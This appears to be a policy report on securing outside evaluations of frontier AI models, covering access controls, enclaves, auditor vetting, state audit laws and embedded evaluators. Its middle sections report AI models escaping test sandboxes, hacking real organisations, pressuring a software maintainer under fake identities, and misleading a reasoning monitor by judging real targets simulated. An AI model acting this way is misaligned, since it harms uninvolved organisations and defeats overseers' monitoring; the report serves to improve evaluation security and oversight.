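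The developer gives each tester an account that requires a physical security key as well as a password. Under the principle of least privilege, each tester gets only the permissions their task requires, so someone who scores answers can't start a training run. The accounts expire automatically on an agreed date.

These precautions matter even if every tester is honest. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets software query a model, and used a substantial amount of credit. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A key to a helpful-only model would have let them get help with harmful tasks until someone noticed or the key expired. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR treated both incidents as near-misses and invested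 more in security.

The auditor fine-tunes the model through an interface that doesn't release the weights. The auditor uploads the demonstrations and chooses the settings, and the developer's servers train a separate copy for the auditor to query. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a broader version called "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model without copying its weights. This would let the auditor study the model's internals too. The interface must still limit what it returns, because activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend tailoring the interface to the agreed evaluation, but a narrow interface can rule out experiments the auditor thinks of later.

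The auditor's test software runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. This test involves only written plans, so the sandbox needs no internet access and its only outside connection can be to the model. During the test, the developer logs each session and reviews the pattern of queries. Thousands of broad questions unrelated to laboratory work might mean that someone is collecting answers to train a replica of the model.

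Specialists can read and score the transcripts inside a secure environment, where software blocks attempts to copy sensitive material out. They then export only the scores and redacted notes. Hurel and colleagues also call for rules on how auditors store, send and keep transcripts. With a protocol for unexpected discoveries, a tester who comes across a dangerous answer would know whom to alert.

When the test ends, the developer closes the accounts, checks for dormant ones it missed, and deletes the trained copy. The contract will probably require the auditor to destroy data as well. Destroying every transcript immediately would be a mistake, because someone may discover a fault in the test much later. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in 2026 by searching months of old test runs. The two sides could keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts for a fixed period, which would allow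 such a search but slightly increase the risk of a leak.

Hurel and colleagues also assign responsibility for these measures. Their table has 21 groups of controls, three for each of their seven risk categories. The developer alone is responsible for eight groups, including all seven technical ones, and shares the other 13 with the auditor. This division makes sense if the developer hosts everything, but auditors and specialist firms often build the test environment themselves. In that case, the contract needs to name the person who checks that the environment is sealed.

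### Keeping the auditor's tests private

The developer's logs would also contain every question the auditor asked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem, in which the model's owner and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private.

In the laboratory example, the auditor may need details of the model's training that the developer considers a trade secret. The developer needs to be sure that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to read the auditor's questions.

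Auditors have good reasons to hide their test questions. If the questions end up in the training data, the model may score well by memorising the answers. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous capability test could train the model to fail or refuse those particular questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine controls worked. Questions about weapons may also contain information that the auditor is not free to share.

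Auditors usually query the model through the developer's own interface and have to trust that nobody keeps their questions. Because of that risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Some developers offer certain customers a service that retains no data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not tell whether external evaluators get it, or whether anyone could verify that no data is kept. Keeping no data would also remove the record a developer needs to spot a stolen account or a tester misusing the model. Auditors are in a weak position to insist on privacy, because most evaluations are voluntary and the developer can withdraw.

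Researchers have proposed several ways to protect both sides:

- A neutral intermediary could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. The developer would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would be one more organisation that could leak hazardous material.
- Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Bucknall and colleagues found that the existing proposals for audits protect the model but let its owner see the tests.
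- An auditor could send code to run beside the model on the developer's servers. This keeps the weights in place, but in the version that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer has to read and approve all the code.
- Secure enclaves could hide the model and the tests from the other side at the same time.

With existing technology, the developer could log only the account, the time and the number of tokens, while the auditor keeps the text of the queries in a sealed archive that both sides open if something looks wrong. This is only a partial solution, because the auditor would still have to trust the developer not to read the queries as they arrive.

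Secrecy also limits how much the developer, which knows its model best, can help the auditor. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the auditor more access and information than have it reveal its tests, even if the auditor then has to rediscover things the developer already knows. The auditor could also run its private tests first, then show the developer some of the questions and stop using those questions in later tests.

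### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a computation without letting even the computer's owner read the data inside. An evaluation in one would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program to run the test. Both can read it, because it contains neither the model nor the questions.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed record of exactly what it has loaded. Both sides check the record.
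3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring rules. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and scores its answers inside the enclave.
5. The enclave releases only the result that both sides agreed on, such as a percentage, and erases everything else.

A single score can carry very little stolen information. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, contains 8 trillion bits. Even a program designed to steal the weights through its scores would need about 800 billion runs.

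But a single score also gives the auditor very little information. It does not show whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or hit a software fault. The agreed program could count such cases, but only those that somebody anticipated. Releasing the transcripts would solve this, but would also release any harmful answers in them.

Both sides still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and to trust that the program has no flaw and that nobody can infer the secrets from outside, for example from the processor's timing or power use. The auditor also needs to know that the developer supplied the right model rather than a weaker one. The enclave could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, but this helps only if the auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the model customers use.

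In 2024, Andrew Trask and others ran a pilot that Bucknall and colleagues describe as an early proof of concept. It hid the weights from the evaluator but revealed the model's architecture, and it covered only benchmarking. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence for using enclaves to run fixed sets of questions than for using them to fine-tune models or test agents that use tools.

Size is another difficulty. The weights of the trillion-parameter model would take up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them would require at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The protection would have to cover every processor and the links between them. Fully fine-tuning the model would take several times as much memory, since training also stores gradients and other intermediate values. An agent that uses tools would need connections to other software, and each connection could leak information.

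### Models that broke into real systems

The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend mainly guard against people who steal, alter or misuse a model, but in the summer of 2026 models caused harm that nobody had asked for. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped their sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records.

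Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations. All six runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

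In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

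Unlike helpful-only models, these models still had their safety training, but they ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. Anthropic later found that the filters on another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents. With the filters off, the sealed environment was the main barrier left, and neither company had checked it thoroughly.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed it, and it came to light while staff were gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious.

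Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it mainly blamed operational errors, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Auditors therefore can't rely on a model to notice that a test has reached the real world.

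Irregular also tested models for other developers. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of Meta's models had behaved similarly, and promised a full account. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that OpenAI disclosed a break-in during a test with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape and that it had no open issues.

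SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. This doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. On either account, problems at one supplier affected tests for three competing developers, which had few other firms to choose from. The SC Media commentary argues that contracts should let a developer find out, even months later, whether a faulty test environment affected its runs. The supplier would therefore need to keep a record of the configuration it used for each run.

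UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

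Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are only a rough guide, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. Faulty prompts also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits.

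The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, though such monitoring could have flagged the behaviour sooner. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

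Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations two days before AISI's incident began, but it did not publicly explain why until two days after the incident ended. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that provide for warnings between a developer and its auditor. Other auditors who test similar models need those warnings too, and Hurel and colleagues separately propose that the industry share information about incidents. METR has since done an initial check of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

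### The halt to outside cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pause in internal tests as brief and says that external tests had resumed by 31 August, 39 days after the halt. This suggests that the internal tests restarted first. If so, Anthropic was for a time testing its unreleased models' hacking ability without any outside check.

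Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong that summer:

| Practice | Related problem |
|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's test environment had an open connection that neither company knew about |
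| Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Some of AISI's agents believed that they had to break the limits to succeed |
| State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access |
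| Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside the limits | AISI noticed the unsanctioned actions after three days |

The auditor runs the live monitor, so a developer can get some assurance without having to review the auditor's tests. But monitors can fail. When Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Auditors should also monitor network traffic, as AISI did, because it shows what a model did regardless of what the model wrote.

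Stricter isolation could make tests less informative. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and a model tested offline may appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access in tests of unreleased models if it can reliably detect and stop runs that exceed their limits.

Stopping a run can also lower a model's score. If a monitor had ended the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions and AISI had counted them all as failures, the success rate could have fallen by up to eight percentage points. Auditors should report stopped runs separately so nobody mistakes them for evidence that the model lacked the ability.

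## Deciding which people and organisations to trust

The controls on accounts, sandboxes and transcripts apply to testers a developer has already admitted, so someone must first decide whom to admit. If the developer admits the wrong person, a dangerous method may reach an attacker. The developer can also choose an auditor who keeps secrets well but is unlikely to find anything embarrassing, which doesn't harm security but makes the audit nearly worthless.

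### What an admission decision has to settle

Some of the questions a developer can ask about an applicant protect the public against misuse, while others protect it against an audit that goes easy on the developer.

| Question about the applicant | Protection against misuse | Protection against a friendly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this the person or organisation it claims to be? | Strong | Very little |
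| Competence: does the applicant know the hazardous field and how to elicit abilities in it? | Some, since skilled testers make fewer dangerous mistakes | Strong, since a weak tester finds little |
| Security practice: can the applicant protect what it learns? | Strong | None |
| Need to know: does the task require this material? | Strong | Harmful if the developer defines the task too narrowly |
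| Independence: would the applicant lose anything by reporting bad news? | Little | Strong |

Competence and independence often conflict. Elicitation is partly a craft, best learned inside a leading developer. A former employee may know exactly where to look for dangerous capabilities, but may also still own shares in the company or hope to return. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and for auditors to disclose their financial relationships. It also suggests that organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. That improves competence but increases the number of people who know the elicitation methods. Several co-authors work for organisations that would probably do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest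 in demand for them.

Strict security requirements tend to favour large firms. A university group may have an excellent virologist but no secure room, while a big consultancy can afford the room but may sell other services to the developer. The developer can ease this problem by providing a secure room, because auditors who take no material away need much less security of their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

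Hurel and colleagues apply established security principles, including need to know, to outside testing. Need to know works well when the developer and auditor agree on the claim under audit and then list the material needed to check it. If the developer alone decides what the auditor needs, it might share the elicitation method that worked best and withhold the ones that failed.

The developer usually answers these questions itself. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the choice of assessor and the timing and scope of the assessment.

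### Testing by governments

A government can investigate its own staff much more thoroughly than a company can investigate a stranger. Officials who grant security clearances typically look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and anyone who leaks classified material can go to prison.

UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says both received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

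Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, shows why clearance matters. From 2024, the agency tested Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for dangerous conversations, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. The agency did not have to share the classified knowledge behind the list.

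In this case, the auditor held the most dangerous information, so the main question was how much the developer's staff could safely learn. With elicitation methods, the developer usually holds it and has to decide what to show the auditor. A government team with security clearance can handle both situations, since it can receive the developer's method and keep its own knowledge secret.

Clearance reduces the risk from insiders but cannot remove it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Clearance also does not ensure that a test is well run. UK AISI's own hacking exercise led to unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

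Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, which protects them from one kind of commercial pressure, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political influence too. A government may want its own AI companies to succeed, or may want to use a model's hacking abilities itself. Its priorities can also change. In 2025, the American government refocused CAISI on national security, including weaknesses in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The testing agreements are also voluntary, so a developer can refuse to be tested.

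### Trusted access for defenders and customers

Trusted access gives vetted people or organisations conditional access to something the public may not have. In cybersecurity, it helps when filters cannot easily tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing the code or an attacker planning to break in. OpenAI therefore considers who is making the request, since the wording is the same in both cases.

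OpenAI started this programme in February 2026 and later reorganised it under the name Daybreak. By August, many defenders were complaining that leading models refused too many legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The terms that OpenAI published in late November describe two levels:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
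| Who can apply | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses; individuals cannot apply, though a few may have access as an exception |
| Main purpose | Defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software | Advanced security assessments and controlled research on vulnerabilities |
| What changes | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |

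The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and a verified security set-up. An earlier version of OpenAI's terms, from November, says that an individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have an eligible paid account, prove their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It makes the decision itself, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

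The terms do not mention auditors as a group. They allow authorised defensive work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A security firm that tried a model on its own practice network might well meet that condition, but three features make Daybreak a poor basis for an audit:

- It reduces refusals without removing them all, so a test could still underestimate the model.
- It does not stop OpenAI from keeping the questions, unless the user separately arranges for OpenAI to retain no data.
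- It covers models that OpenAI already offers to customers, whereas an auditor may need one that it has not released.

The terms can also change quickly. The earlier November version kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for everyone at the Blue level. Under the later version, Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get fewer refusals. An auditor working under these terms would have to record which safeguards applied on the day of each test.

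OpenAI's biology programmes also serve people who want to use the models, and OpenAI selects them mainly by organisation. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's general models to vetted organisations for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants have to describe their organisation and planned work. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their governance, biosafety and security. GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, is available to eligible institutions that do legitimate scientific research, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

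These checks can show that a laboratory is real and works safely, but they are less useful for establishing its independence. Requiring an existing service agreement would also favour customers. OpenAI gives auditors such as SecureBio and the two government institutes access in other ways, for particular evaluations.

Anthropic also restricts some models to selected organisations. The practices it asks of outside cyber testers mostly cover how they run a test, with little on how Anthropic chooses them. An unauthorised group reportedly reached one of its restricted models through a worker at a contractor. Vetting customers and auditors would not have stopped this, so the checks have to cover suppliers too.

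### Restricted methods in biology

Biologists have twice had to decide publicly who should see a hazardous method. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive the full version.

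Nobody had a working system for choosing those recipients. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because restricted distribution looked impractical. The American board considered revised versions in March and changed its recommendation. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full that year.

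The second case involved the screening software that companies making DNA to order use to detect requests for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his co-authors reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software failed to recognise the DNA that encoded them. Before publication, the researchers worked with the suppliers to improve the software, but the improved versions still missed a few per cent of the most worrying designs.

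The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, manages access to sensitive data and methods that researchers withheld when they published their main findings. It sorts the material by hazard and reviews each applicant's identity and reasons for wanting access.

The H5N1 plan failed partly because the board proposed restricted access before anyone had organised it. AI developers should therefore agree on who will review applicants before a model produces a dangerous result, because by then release may be only days away. The arrangement with IBBIS is also useful because an outside body handles the requests, so the researchers do not choose their own critics, and because an applicant who needs only the less hazardous material does not have to pass the checks for the rest.

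Other features would be harder to apply to AI. Wittmann and his co-authors wanted other scientists to build on their work, while an AI developer may have commercial reasons to keep its elicitation method from everyone. IBBIS also handles a fixed set of material from one project. An equivalent body for AI would receive new methods from competing companies with every major model, and would become an attractive target for thieves.

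The developer has one advantage over the biologists, who cannot take back a paper once they have shared it. The developer can end an auditor's access to a model or a large dataset, although it cannot make the auditor forget a method.

### How state law defines an auditor

Two American states have begun to write some of these criteria into law. Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's governor signed two laws on outside evaluation in September, and one of them, AB 1405, creates the state's registry of auditors, CIO Dive reports.

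The audit requirement in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AB 1405 covers anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
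| Main requirement | Large developers must commission an independent audit every year | Auditors must register before they offer or conduct a covered audit |
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | 1 January 2029 |
| Competence | The auditor must have employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety | The audit team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills |
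| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | The auditor may not have interests that impair its judgement or audit its own work |
| Security | The developer may set conditions | The law sets no requirement |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right of access |

Neither law mentions elicitation or gives auditors an explicit right to see test methods. The Illinois law comes closer, because the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties, which include following its own published framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A developer might commit in that framework to fine-tuning each model before deciding whether it has crossed a danger threshold. An auditor could hardly check that the developer had done so without seeing records of the fine-tuning, so those records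 should count as reasonably necessary.

If the framework promises only to "assess" the model, the auditor has a weaker claim to the details. The law could therefore encourage developers to write vague frameworks. An auditor might still rely on another duty, not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It could argue that judging whether a claim about a model's abilities is misleading requires knowing how the developer tested it. Nobody has tried either argument, because the first audits are more than a year away. The audit provisions also do not say who decides what is necessary.

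The Illinois law also lets developers require auditors to read material at the developer's premises, without copying it or taking notes. These restrictions suit hazardous methods, but an auditor who has to compare hundreds of transcripts from memory will miss things. Allowing notes that stay on the premises would be a reasonable compromise.

In California, an auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This gives a developer some reason to cooperate, but the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Many dangerous capability evaluations may also fall outside the law. For example, biologists who test a model at a developer's voluntary request are measuring what the model can do, rather than whether the company's controls comply with state law.

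Registration would not show that an auditor can safely receive a hazardous method. An applicant must submit contact details, relevant certifications, a short description of its services and its standard procedures. The law does not require background checks, and the registry must state that a listing is not a state endorsement.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends. The law still limits moves in the other direction, as an audit firm cannot assign someone to audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company during the previous 12 months. Together, these rules are weaker than the two-way cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

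California also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years. This helps anyone who later investigates a poor audit, but if the documents include dangerous transcripts, it also gives thieves more time to steal them. An auditor working under both laws could also face a developer in Illinois that forbids it to take copies. They would then need to agree on a record that supports the findings without reproducing the hazardous material. This could include scores, settings and a coded index to transcripts that the developer keeps.

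### Critics, academics and open admission

A developer that chooses its own auditors can exclude people who have criticised it, without a rule against them, by saying that their security is inadequate or that it has no time to supervise them. Academics are at a particular disadvantage because they need to publish, often work with students from many countries, and seldom have facilities that would satisfy a security team. The auditors it approves may then be those who already have a good relationship with the company.

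One alternative is to admit everyone who passes an identity and background check, but this would greatly increase the risk of a leak, and better vetting would help less than one might expect. In the invented example used earlier to compare leaks with missed dangers, the chance of a leak within a year rose from 2.5% with five people to 92% with 500.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to see a method and two of them intend to misuse it. A background check rejects three-quarters of dishonest applicants and a fifth of honest ones. About 800 people pass, and the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. If the developer admits only 10 of those who passed, picked at random, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Limiting the number of people admitted reduces the risk far more than the check does, and the check also turns away about 200 honest people.

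But a developer would be unlikely to pick the 10 at random. An outside body could choose them from a list of competent and independent auditors, while the developer kept the right to object on security grounds. If the developer had to give that body written reasons, it would be harder to use security as an excuse for rejecting a critic.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at different levels, with endorsements for particular specialities. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, which could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. These institutions would take time to build, and established auditors might use the standards to keep out newcomers.

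Critics could also see less sensitive facts, such as the number of attempts and the token budget, without joining the small group that handles the most hazardous material. This would address much of the complaint about exclusion at little risk.

### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Some researchers test models without an invitation, using the same access as the public. They can find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that a chosen auditor overlooks, but the testing may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then suspend their accounts or sue them. A legal safe harbour would protect them if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules.

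In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research or suspend the accounts of people who do it. A suspension can end a project long before any court case begins.

Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to provide safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices. They also warn against a liability gap, in which careless testing harms someone and nobody has to pay for the damage. For example, a researcher who lets a model attack a real company's network should not escape responsibility by calling it a safety test.

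The rules have to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. They could require people to register a project in advance, use only systems they have permission to test, report dangerous findings privately to the developer and keep harmful outputs secure. A developer that held the register would know who was testing its model, so registration would work better if an independent body held it.

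A safe harbour does not entitle anyone to a helpful-only model or a developer's elicitation method, so an uninvited researcher will usually learn less about a model's full ability than an auditor with access to them could. The protection is still useful because the developer does not choose who receives it.

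## Auditors working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator examines material inside the company, whereas in most audits the developer sends it out, for example as a set of transcripts or a description of its methods. The evaluator sees far more of the company than an uninvited researcher does, but depends on it for nearly everything, including a desk and a laptop.

Working inside the company suits elicitation methods well because the auditor can read the training data, the settings and the record of failed attempts on the company's own machines, without a second copy on an outside server that could be stolen. But auditors remember what they read, and companies worry that auditors could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

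An auditor working inside the company can also check claims that an auditor reviewing only documents has to take on trust, such as OpenAI's attestation about elicitation techniques for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Inside OpenAI, METR could have used the code and training records to look for a technique that the company had overlooked, and asked the engineers what they had tried and dropped.

In return, the company decides which systems the auditor can open and which employees will answer questions. If the auditor works on a company laptop, the company may be able to see what the auditor has been looking for, which brings back the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues described. "Embedded" arrangements can therefore differ greatly in how much access and privacy the auditor has.

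### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried such an arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

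OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the auditors were not free to disclose such redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Auditing elicitation methods on these terms would protect them very well, since almost nothing would leave the building except what two people remembered. But readers of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a reservation about its own work.

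### Anthropic's programme

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them access comparable to an employee's. This would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

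METR's team followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather show this material to evaluators and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

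UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier at the time, so Accenture must have been in a lower tier, despite the September pledge.

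METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of METR's terms. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

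Press reports had listed customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic could redact. The stated aim of the November redactions, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", seems much broader. A method that elicits more of a model's capabilities would also help competitors, so Anthropic could probably redact it for the same reason. The audit could still be useful if METR could say whether the method was good enough.

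### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

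OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment (behaving as the developer intends) or control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs.

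METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see samples of intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

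The published terms are most detailed for Apollo Research and Transluce, and they differ noticeably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and earlier versions of them, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts and safety documents |
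| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves employees in advance | OpenAI approves researchers in advance |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information; special rules for what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

All three can tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood Research could not do after the summer pilot.

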